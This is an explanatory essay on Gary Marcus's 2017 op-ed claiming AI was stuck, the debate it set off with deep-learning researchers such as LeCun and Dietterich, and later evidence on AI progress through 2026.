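# Gary Marcus's 2017 op-ed "Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck" and the replies of deep-learning researchers

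## What did Marcus argue in 2017, and what did he mean by "stuck"?

In "Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward", an opinion article that the New York Times published in its Sunday opinion section on 29 July 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AI was failing to progress towards general intelligence, meaning the breadth and flexibility of human thought. He also argued that a large international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics organisation, could help. This account of his reasoning relies on talks and essays from 2016 to early 2018 in which he made the same case, and on other writers' descriptions, rather than on the text of the op-ed.

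Marcus was a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, where much of his research was on how children learn language. He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in December 2016, and launched Uber's AI laboratory before leaving in March 2017. Joyner (2017) remarked in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* that someone with that record might be expected to be one of AI's biggest cheerleaders.

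### The ideas in dispute

Most of the enthusiasm in 2017 was about deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number that sets its strength. Input units represent, for example, the pixels of an image, output units represent the possible answers, and layers of "hidden" units lie in between. Suppose a network is being trained to read handwritten digits. It receives an image of a 2 and produces an answer, and an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how to change each connection's number to bring the answer a little closer to "2". After enough rounds, the network usually gives the right answer for its training images and for new images that resemble them.

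This is supervised learning, because people have labelled every training image with the right answer. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. For instance, a network might try to predict the next frame of a video, with the actual frame serving as the right answer. Supervised learning made deep learning famous in 2012, when a network with 60 million adjustable numbers learned from roughly a million labelled photographs and set a new standard on ImageNet, an object-recognition challenge. Marcus recounted this in *Deep Learning* (2018), his follow-up to the op-ed.

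Symbol manipulation, an older tradition in AI, means computing with explicit symbols and rules, as algebra, logic and ordinary programs do. The formula f = ma gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including new values. Marcus had argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack this kind of generality, and he illustrated the problem with a small experiment in 1997. He trained networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, computing f(x) = x, but used only even numbers in training. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, turning 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 as the last digit. A one-line program that returns x doesn't make this mistake. These networks were much simpler than those in use by 2017, so the experiment can't establish what the later ones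 could do, but Marcus thought they still had the same weakness.

Innateness is structure that a mind or machine has before it learns from experience. It comes in degrees, and deep learning already used a little of it. Most image-recognition networks rely on convolution, a wiring scheme associated with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook in 2017. Convolution builds in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognize it separately at each position. Marcus wanted much more built in, including notions of space, time and objects like those developmental psychologists attribute to infants.

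### The argument in Geneva

On 7 June 2017, seven weeks before the op-ed appeared, Marcus spoke in Geneva at the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) contains rough live captions of the whole argument, and TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) reprints the agency's tidier summary. Marcus began by arguing that "strong AI", his term for what researchers now more often call artificial general intelligence, was not nearly as close as many people believed.

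Marcus challenged a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, who had written that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Marcus called this half right, adding that there must also be an enormous supply of directly relevant labelled data. If a task met both conditions, there was "a fighting chance" of automating it. The board game Go meets the data requirement because its rules never change and a program can play an unlimited number of games. Politics does not meet it, and neither do most of the problems that the humanitarian organisations in the audience had come to discuss.

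Marcus granted that the field had made real progress in perception, but mostly in sorting things into categories, and seeing involves more than that. One of his slides showed a dog lifting a barbell. In an earlier talk that used the same example, he said a network could probably identify the barbell and, with luck, the dog, but he was sure it would not detect that the scene was unusual. He thought the field had made much less headway on common sense, analogy, language and reasoning. For language, he gave the example of asking what transistors cost when Apple released the Mac Plus computer. The release date was on Wikipedia, but no search engine of the time would combine it with a history of transistor prices.

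He then listed what he saw as the obstacles. One was engineering. Programmers build large systems from smaller modules that they can test and rely on, but a machine-learning model comes with no guarantee that it will still work when the data change. It may work on ordinary days and fail at Christmas, when its assumptions no longer hold. Another obstacle was that statistics are not the same as knowledge. Marcus described a magazine cover showing a robot sitting on a tree branch with a chainsaw. He pointed out that nobody wants it to learn which side to cut from 50,000 labelled examples, because in some of them it would fall out of the tree.

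The obstacle closest to Marcus's own field was what he called a bias towards assuming that "everything is learnt". LeCun hoped that intelligence would emerge if networks watched a great deal of video and learned from it unsupervised. Marcus wished him luck but doubted it would work. He gave the counterexample of the baby ibex, a mountain goat that can climb a steep slope soon after birth. It can't have learned this by trial and error, because an ibex that fell once wouldn't survive to reproduce. He concluded that "we need more innateness" to build intelligent agents. He debated the matter with LeCun that October. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) extended the argument to game-playing programs whose makers said the programs had started from a blank slate.

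The ibex is good evidence that some animals are born with complex skills, but weaker evidence about machines. An ibex needs innate skill because a mistake could kill it, whereas a program in a simulator can fail a million times with almost no harm. Marcus (2016) had already made this point in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* about DeepMind's system for playing Atari video games, which could replay a game endlessly and had only eighteen possible moves at any moment (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button). A household robot has vastly more options and much less room for error; Marcus's example was that nobody wants it to put the cat in the dishwasher even once. His case for innateness is therefore strongest where data are scarce or mistakes do serious harm, and how much of intelligence fits that description was one of the points in dispute.

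Marcus suggested that "no existing approach to AI research" might get the field efficiently to its next stage. In the talk this was mainly a complaint about institutions, though out of context it sounds like a verdict on deep learning. Companies concentrated on commercialising the latest techniques, and university groups were small and worked too independently of one another. Hill (2018), in *Why we need a CERN for AI*, gives a fuller version of the complaint. Machine reading, meaning software that understands what it reads, draws on several subfields of AI and would take a single university laboratory a lifetime, while corporate laboratories have the resources but use them for problems such as advertising and content monitoring. Marcus therefore pointed to CERN, just up the road from the summit, as a model. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributes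 the 2017 call for a "CERN for AI" to Marcus alone.

A reader can accept the technical half of this argument and reject the institutional half, or the reverse. Even if deep learning lacked ideas from psychology and symbolic AI, a few good university groups might have supplied them without a giant laboratory. And someone who thought deep learning was doing very well could still want a public body to own the results. Public ownership was another of Marcus's reasons for the laboratory, because he feared that a handful of companies would control AI through patents.

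### A water bottle and a pen

Marcus illustrated the state of the field with an image-recognition app he had tried in a hotel room in Hong Kong. In the three results he showed, the app correctly answered "water bottle" twice and wrongly answered "pen" once. He called such errors hallucinations. His other example was a captioning program that did well on pictures of people playing frisbee and of a motorcyclist on a dirt road, but described another picture as a refrigerator full of food and drinks. He explained elsewhere that this picture showed a street sign with stickers on it.

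A single error like this refutes any claim that the app recognises everyday objects without fail. A person with normal eyesight who can name a water bottle twice will not call the next one a pen, so the mistake also suggests that what the app had learned about bottles was not quite what people know about them.

Three photographs, shown by a speaker who had announced that he meant to provoke, are not enough to estimate how often such errors happen. The example also doesn't show whether the fault lay with deep learning in general or with one company's product, its training data or the angle of the shot. To judge whether a field is stuck, one would want the same test run on the systems of 2015, 2016 and 2017, because one bad answer is compatible with rapid improvement, slow improvement or none.

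Systematic tests are stronger evidence than single examples, and researchers ran some in 2017. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about a short passage by picking out the relevant words. When they added a distracting sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%, a result that Marcus later cited in support of his view. Because they measured the effect of a controlled change across many models, the weakness can't be put down to one unlucky example. The result shows that the models of that year were brittle, but leaves open whether their successors would be.

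### Three things "stuck" could mean

"Stuck" in the headline could mean at least three things. It could mean that systems had stopped improving at the tasks researchers set them, that they were improving but only at narrow tasks, or that the method could not reach general intelligence, however good it became at other things. These claims need different evidence, and much of the later argument about Marcus comes from people interpreting the word differently.

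Marcus did not claim that scores had stopped rising. In Geneva he called progress in narrow AI "exponential" and mentioned chess ratings as something one could plot. A year earlier he had described speech recognition as one of the most impressive advances and said that deep learning beat people at telling dog breeds apart. He came closest to saying that scores had stalled in January 2018, when he opened his follow-up paper with a remark by the Google researcher François Chollet that vision and speech had entered a period of diminishing returns.

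Marcus's clearest and most frequent claim was that the gains were narrow. His Geneva talk is largely a list of tasks that worked within limits. Speech recognition worked in quiet rooms with native speakers, and language understanding worked when the topic was film times. He repeated the point after the op-ed, at a seminar in November 2017, where he argued that 80% accuracy might be enough for advertising or recommendations but not for medical diagnosis or driverless cars, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017).

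Marcus said that there were no data on strong AI, but also that there had been no progress towards it since ELIZA, a conversation program of the 1960s. The first claim undercuts the second, because without a measure of general intelligence in machines, nobody can show whether it is rising or flat. Marcus was making a judgement, based on many examples of failure, that systems still lacked something basic. That was a reasonable judgement for a cognitive scientist to make in 2017.

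His statements differ on whether the method could ever get there. In 2016 he said that the field had reached a "local maximum", a term from optimisation. A walker in fog who only ever goes uphill will reach the top of some hill, but it may not be the highest, and reaching a higher one means first going down. Scores can likewise rise every year while the field heads for the wrong summit, so rising scores alone would not refute him. But he was cautious, saying he was "not sure" that big data was bringing researchers closer to understanding language or reasoning. He was blunter in a September 2017 tweet, reproduced in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*, where he wrote that deep learning "is not enough, and we need to start over". He presented this as something that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the method's founders, had just confirmed.

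Marcus's longer statements support adding to deep learning, as "not enough" implies, rather than replacing it, as "start over" implies. By January 2018 he was calling deep learning one tool among many, to be kept for perception and combined with symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. He also conceded there that with infinite data and infinite computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. His objection therefore depended on how far deep learning could go with real data and real computers, which neither he nor his opponents knew in 2017.

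## How did deep-learning researchers answer?

Few direct replies to the op-ed from deep-learning researchers are known. The best-known rebuttals, from January 2018, were to Marcus's follow-up paper, which made a longer, more technical case and did not mention the laboratory he had proposed in the op-ed. Between the op-ed and those rebuttals, Marcus debated LeCun in public, and several prominent researchers expressed their own doubts about deep learning, though not in response to him.

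The closest thing to a direct reply concerned Marcus's proposal for a CERN-like laboratory rather than the technology. Zachary Lipton, then a PhD candidate in computer science at the University of California, wrote on his blog, *Approximately Correct*, about a week he spent at a machine-learning workshop in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2017. His post apparently starts from the op-ed and its proposal, then turns to the spread of research to new places. Lipton (2017) suspected that Armenia's future in AI depended less on invited guests like himself than on local students. He expected Yerevan to produce thousands of promising students over the next few years, and thought they might be able to compete internationally as science became less centralised. Property prices in San Francisco and London, he thought, might even give them an advantage.

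Marcus thought that small groups working separately were part of the problem, whereas Lipton was glad to see more groups in more places. An international laboratory could hire people from Yerevan, but that would take them out of the local research scene that Lipton hoped would grow. His point about decentralisation doesn't bear on whether deep learning had stalled. Lipton wasn't hostile to Marcus, who thanked him for comments on a draft of the January paper.

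### Doubts inside the field

François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher who created the neural-network software library Keras, had made a similar technical case before the op-ed appeared. His essay *The limitations of deep learning* is dated May 2017, and Jack Clark quoted it in his newsletter *Import AI* on 24 July, five days before the op-ed.

Chollet's argument starts from geometry. A deep-learning model turns its input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer moves the points a little, and training adjusts the layers until the points end up in the right places, such as all the cats in one region. The training method requires these movements to be smooth and continuous. He compared the process to uncrumpling a ball of paper, one small movement at a time.

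A model of this kind needs examples spread densely over the space, because it has little basis for its outputs where there are no examples. Chollet called this "local generalization" and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can cope with situations they have never met. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the Moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

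Marcus had drawn much the same conclusion from his 1997 experiment with even numbers, and he acknowledged the similarity. Chollet was more skeptical than Marcus about scaling (using more data, more computation and larger networks). Marcus granted that infinite data might be enough, but Chollet thought that reasoning and long-term planning were out of reach however much data one used. He wrote that even with millions of software descriptions, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, nobody could train a deep-learning model to read a description and produce the program. Models have since learned to do this. Chollet suggested having machines learn modular, reusable computer programs, which is close to the symbolic half of what Marcus wanted.

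Geoffrey Hinton's doubts got more attention. In mid-September 2017 he told Steve LeVine of Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the training method he had helped to establish in a 1986 paper. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said. LeVine also reported that other scientists at the same Toronto conference still saw a core role for the method. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reproduces his report.

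The remark supported Marcus's case less than his tweet about it implied. Hinton agreed with him that something was missing, but the two men had very different ideas about what. Marcus himself attributed Hinton's suspicion to back-propagation's dependence on labelled data. *Challenging Field*, a news item from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, mentions a different worry, that back-propagation doesn't work enough like the brain. Both are complaints about how networks learn, and neither is an argument for symbols. In *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), James Somers reported Hinton's view that a thought is a big pattern of neural activity and not a sentence inside the head. According to Marcus's later essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Hinton gave a talk in 2015 comparing the belief in formal symbolic reasoning to the old belief that light needs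 an ether to travel through.

Hinton proposed "capsules", an artificial version of the columns of neurons in the brain's cortex. Convolution helps a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture, but not from a new angle. Hinton and his co-authors warned that making convolutional networks handle other changes of viewpoint would take exponentially more feature detectors or labelled images. Capsules were meant to avoid this, but they had not yet improved his networks much, which Hinton called "just a temporary annoyance".

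Somers went further than Hinton and wondered whether researchers had already got nearly everything they could out of back-propagation, in which case progress might plateau. That is close to the op-ed's headline. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, also agreed at a Montreal conference in October that deep-learning research had slowed, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018).

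### The debate with LeCun

Marcus and LeCun debated at New York University on 5 October 2017, with the philosopher David Chalmers as moderator. The university's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness organised the event and summarised their positions in its announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* LeCun held that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most, while Marcus argued that systems built this way would stay limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains.

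The evening was friendly. Marcus recalled in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that he opened with a list of points on which he and LeCun agreed, which he had sent to LeCun earlier that day and LeCun had quickly accepted. LeCun was willing to admit that the field had a long way to go. In a lecture that November, he said that machine learning's current paradigm was incomplete, according to Vodrahalli's (2017) notes, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*.

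They disagreed about how much of the missing part programmers would have to build in. Marcus presented ten candidates, including representations of objects, algebra-like operations over variables, causality, and the distinction between a type and a token (cups in general and the particular cup on your desk, for example). Chalmers pressed LeCun, who answered that none of the ten needed to be innate. This is Marcus's account, but it fits what LeCun has said since. In January 2026, LeCun told the Financial Times that "intelligence really is about learning", in an interview quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026).

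LeCun's answer seems at odds with his best-known work, because one of the ten candidates was translational invariance, which convolution builds in. Stanford's *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors*, a summary of a discussion between LeCun and the linguist Christopher Manning, describes convolution as an innate prior. Marcus also quoted a 1989 paper in which LeCun wrote that good generalisation on real problems requires some built-in knowledge of the task.

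The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because LeCun could consistently hold both that convolution is a useful shortcut and that a network without it could learn the same thing from more examples. On that view, whether machinery needs to be innate depends on how much data and computing power is available.

Marcus later wrote the question as a formula, cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), where *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to zero. No working system can have all three at zero, because any learner needs some rule for generalizing from the examples it has seen to ones it hasn't, and the No Free Lunch theorem implies that no such rule is best for every problem. The practical question was how small *a*, *r* and *k* could be.

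LeCun's side gained its best evidence later that month, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The program learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat earlier versions of AlphaGo. Marcus disputed that it was a blank slate, because DeepMind's researchers had built in the rules, the board, convolution and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores moves and countermoves while keeping statistics on how they turn out. They had even built in the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated. They left this out of the later version that played chess, where it isn't true.

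Marcus was right about the program, but this gives little support to his list. The rules of Go are nothing like an infant's notion of an object, and the result was striking because so much human knowledge of Go strategy turned out to be unnecessary. Marcus admitted that his positive case was the weaker half of his argument, since he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many different problems.

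He also found that few AI researchers discussed the question. Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, told him by email that most of his colleagues probably considered symbolic rules a useful way to add prior knowledge in engineering, but "too heavy-handed" to contribute to a plausible theory of general intelligence.

### The quarrel of January 2018

The tone changed on 2 January 2018, when Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed ten concerns. One was that networks needed enormous numbers of examples, whereas a person can learn a new concept from a definition. For example, someone told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 knows at once whether they have one. Another was that what networks learned transferred badly. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that a system trained on the brick-breaking video game Breakout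 failed after small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle to a different height.

Four more concerns were about knowledge and reasoning. Deep learning had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences, struggled to infer things that a text didn't state, made little use of what people already knew, and could not inherently tell causes from correlations. The remaining four were practical concerns that the systems were opaque, easy to fool, hard to engineer with and dependent on a world that changes little. Marcus traced many of these problems to the fault he had found in 1997, that networks could fill in gaps between their training examples but not go beyond them.

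Dietterich replied within two days in a series of at least ten tweets. He called the paper disappointing because it barely addressed achievements such as translation and made ImageNet, with its thousand categories, sound small. His main technical objection was that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings". A mapping takes the network from input to output, and a representation is what the network forms in between. He explained that a translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and generates the translation from that representation. He added that this "works better than anything GOFAI ever produced". GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned AI", is a nickname for the symbolic tradition. LeCun endorsed the thread, writing "Tom is exactly right."

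Marcus had already granted the point about representations. He noted in his paper that networks form internal units that respond to horizontal lines, for example, or to more complex parts of a picture. He objected that these representations had no explicit variables and no hierarchy. He cited experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni on recurrent networks, a type then common in language work. The networks did well when the test differed little from the training data, but failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts systematically in new ways. A translation system can have this weakness and still be very useful, because much of what people want translated resembles something in its training data.

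Dietterich's argument was stronger on translation itself. Marcus's paper mentions translation only in passing, although it is an awkward case for him. He had written that deep learning excels at sorting inputs into a limited number of categories, but a translator has to produce whole sentences. Symbolic methods had also not done better, despite decades of work. Still, success in translation answers only part of the op-ed's case, because a program that translates well and does nothing else is still narrow. Marcus had not claimed that results had stopped improving. In his Nautilus essay that December, he accepted that nobody would now use rules for speech recognition, but argued that symbols should help with abstract reasoning and language. He admitted that neither camp had solved those problems yet.

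Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of "deep learning". Dietterich described it as a new style of programming, in which researchers assemble systems from reusable parts such as convolution and memory units and then train them. Marcus had praised some of the same work, including networks with an external memory, as a tentative step towards combining neural networks with symbols. So Dietterich could call a system deep learning while Marcus called the same system a hybrid. Under Dietterich's broad definition, it is hard to see how anyone could test the claim that deep learning needs a supplement, because any supplement that worked would count as deep learning.

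LeCun's own criticism was that Marcus might have confused deep learning with supervised learning. The paper shows that Marcus knew the difference. He wrote that deep learning and unsupervised learning "are not in logical opposition", and discussed LeCun's proposal to train networks on unlabelled video. Marcus thought this useful, but expected such systems to need just as much data and still to lack explicit variables. LeCun had a stronger case about emphasis, since Marcus had defined deep learning, "as it is primarily used", as a way of classifying patterns, and had put most other uses in a footnote. But that emphasis fairly reflected the field at the time. In his November lecture, LeCun himself had put supervised learning at about 95% of machine learning's applications, according to Vodrahalli's notes.

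This objection weakens Marcus's 2017 case more than any other raised that January. In Geneva he had relied heavily on the shortage of labelled data, which would matter far less if networks could learn from ordinary text and video. He could still have argued that networks lack the means to reason abstractly, but the paper includes no experiment showing that unsupervised training would leave this weakness in place. LeCun's alternative was also mostly a hope in 2018, though it became much more than that once language models began to learn from unlabelled text by predicting the next word.

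LeCun also said that the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had ever made was "exactly zero". The paper does contain suggestions, including hybrid systems, ideas from developmental psychology and harder tests, such as a robot that can put up a tent or assemble IKEA shelves from instructions. But these are mostly goals and directions, and a researcher who agreed with all of them would still have had to invent the method. The complaint would not fit the op-ed, because its main recommendation was to create an institution. The January replies quoted by Synced did not discuss that proposal.

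Some researchers took Marcus's side. The Next Web reported a tweet by Jonathan Mugan, who said he loved deep learning but agreed with the paper and wanted machines that could reason from first principles. The argument resumed in November 2018, after Marcus praised an interview in which Bengio said that deep learning needed to be extended to reasoning and causality. By Marcus's account, LeCun replied that someone who didn't develop algorithms had no right to criticise, which Marcus called absurd. Dietterich made the better point that nobody had established what deep learning's limits were. Marcus conceded that there were no formal proofs, but thought the repeated failures in reasoning and language comprehension were strong evidence of some limit. That evidence was good for the networks of 2018 but much weaker for later ones.

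In spring 2019, the machine-learning company BigML reviewed the feud in *Deep Learning Part 1 Not as Deep as You Think*. A former professor on its staff wrote that Marcus seemed to be unaware of certain truths about machine learning, or to be ignoring them, and that LeCun seemed basically to agree with Marcus's ideas "in a way that's unsatisfying for Marcus".

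## Was deep learning stuck?

The claim was already wrong in July 2017 if "stuck" meant that systems had stopped improving. Five days before the op-ed appeared, Clark reported the results of the final ImageNet contest. The best entry misclassified 2.25% of the photographs, down from about 15% in 2012, a reduction of roughly 85% in five years. The state of the art may have been even better, because many organisations probably tested their systems privately and entered only when it suited them.

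A low error rate on ImageNet doesn't show whether the field was getting closer to general intelligence. The networks chose from a fixed list of a thousand categories, the test photographs resembled the training ones, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. A network could score perfectly and still miss that a dog lifting a barbell is odd, because it was scored only on category labels.

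Researchers were also still producing new ideas. On 12 June 2017, five days after Marcus spoke in Geneva, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models. That October, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio agreed that deep-learning research had slowed, although the paper had come out only four months earlier.

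A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words and represents each one as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the keys of the words in the passage, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *d* is the length of a key. In "the ibex climbed because it was hungry", a trained network can give "ibex" a large weight when updating "it". Many layers repeat the operation. Earlier language networks mostly processed one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

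### Longer tasks

A test like ImageNet stops being useful once scores approach 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through many steps, attempts each task six times. METR then fits the curve *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*) to the results, where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon" *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

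In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, so progress had sped up.

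The trend is more certain than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

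Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so tenfold increases do not always represent equal progress. But the growth since March 2025 came after this easier range, so this finding does not account for it.

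A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to specify. The time horizon is strong evidence that progress didn't stop, but it can't show how broad the progress was.

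### Breadth

In 2017 it was fair to call deep learning's gains narrow. The network that won ImageNet could only label photographs, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. By 2026 a single model could write software, answer questions about pictures and work on mathematical problems.

The Remote Labor Index tests this kind of breadth on paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still fell short of a professional's standard on more than half of the projects, but a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field is stuck.

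Mathematics changed even more. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of the generalised hypothesis written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It also cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, who called the model "jagged AGI", meaning roughly that its abilities are general but very uneven.

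The unevenness is clear in ordinary research work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Fable 5.2 at 82%, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, did not improve on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

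METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The designs had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents did on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

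In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he got a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, this time at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate from real work, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. But that seems unlikely to explain a factor of 133.

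In 2017 each system had one task, so the limits of deep learning mostly followed subject matter. By 2026 they depend much more on whether anyone can easily check the answer. Laboratories now use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and a program can automatically reward a correct proof or working code. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder. Marcus's complaint about narrow gains therefore still applies, though less strongly.

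### Seeing and reasoning

In Geneva, Marcus said that the real progress was in perception and that reasoning lagged far behind. By 2026, reasoning had largely overtaken perception.

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a test of 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had gotten wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family. Much of that drop is to be expected, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Still, anyone relying on a system needs it to be right every time, which was the point of Marcus's story about the water bottle and the pen.

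Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these visual problems than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, gave 522 tasks to 24 models and classified 8,573 failures by cause. Errors in perception caused 53% of them, and errors in inferring something not directly visible caused 41%. Errors in abstract reasoning, which Marcus had thought deep learning was worst at, caused only 5%.

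These are shares of the errors, not error rates, and a test made of pictures will naturally produce many errors of seeing. The best models also see far better than the systems of 2017. Marcus had said that progress in perception was mostly in sorting things into categories, and many of the remaining failures involve other tasks, such as judging which way a person is facing or whether two overlapping objects in a picture really touch. He was right that recognising objects was only part of seeing, but wrong to expect reasoning to be the harder problem for neural networks.

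### The argument over scaling

The remaining sense of "stuck" is that deep learning could not reach general intelligence however much it improved. Marcus had expressed this in 2012 in a line he quotes in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022): "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon."

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made the case for simply building larger networks. It found that a language model's error in predicting the next word, *L*, falls as a power of the model's size, *L* = (*c*/*N*)^*α*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network and *c* is a constant. With *α* at about 0.076, a network ten times larger has an error about 16% lower. Error followed similar laws as data and computation increased. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote that it was "all about scale now".

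Marcus argued in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that scaling laws were observed regularities that might stop holding, and that predicting words better was not the same as understanding them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by wishing for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

By February 2025 Marcus thought events had proved him right. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. His main example was xAI's Grok 3, which had fifteen times the computing power of its predecessor but still invented an earthquake in Montana and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. He also noted that companies were turning to "test-time compute", which gives a model more time to reason before it answers. He expected this to help in mathematics and coding, where verified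 training data are easy to generate, but probably not in the open-ended real world.

Marcus was right on the narrow point that bigger networks and more text would not be enough by themselves. The companies added other kinds of training to produce the systems of 2026. His forecast of where the new methods would work best also fits the results from METR and OpenAI well. But he badly underestimated how far those methods would go. Within two years of his describing the companies as making "mild improvements", AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The Remote Labor Index shows that the gains also spread to work that no program can grade.

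His earlier doubts were stronger and have held up less well. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning had "little to offer" problems of commonsense reasoning, and in 2020 that expecting reasoning to emerge from larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". Much of the reasoning in later models came from reinforcement learning, so a strict reader could defend the second remark. But that training started from networks that had already learned from text, and it didn't use the explicit cognitive models that Marcus thought were missing.

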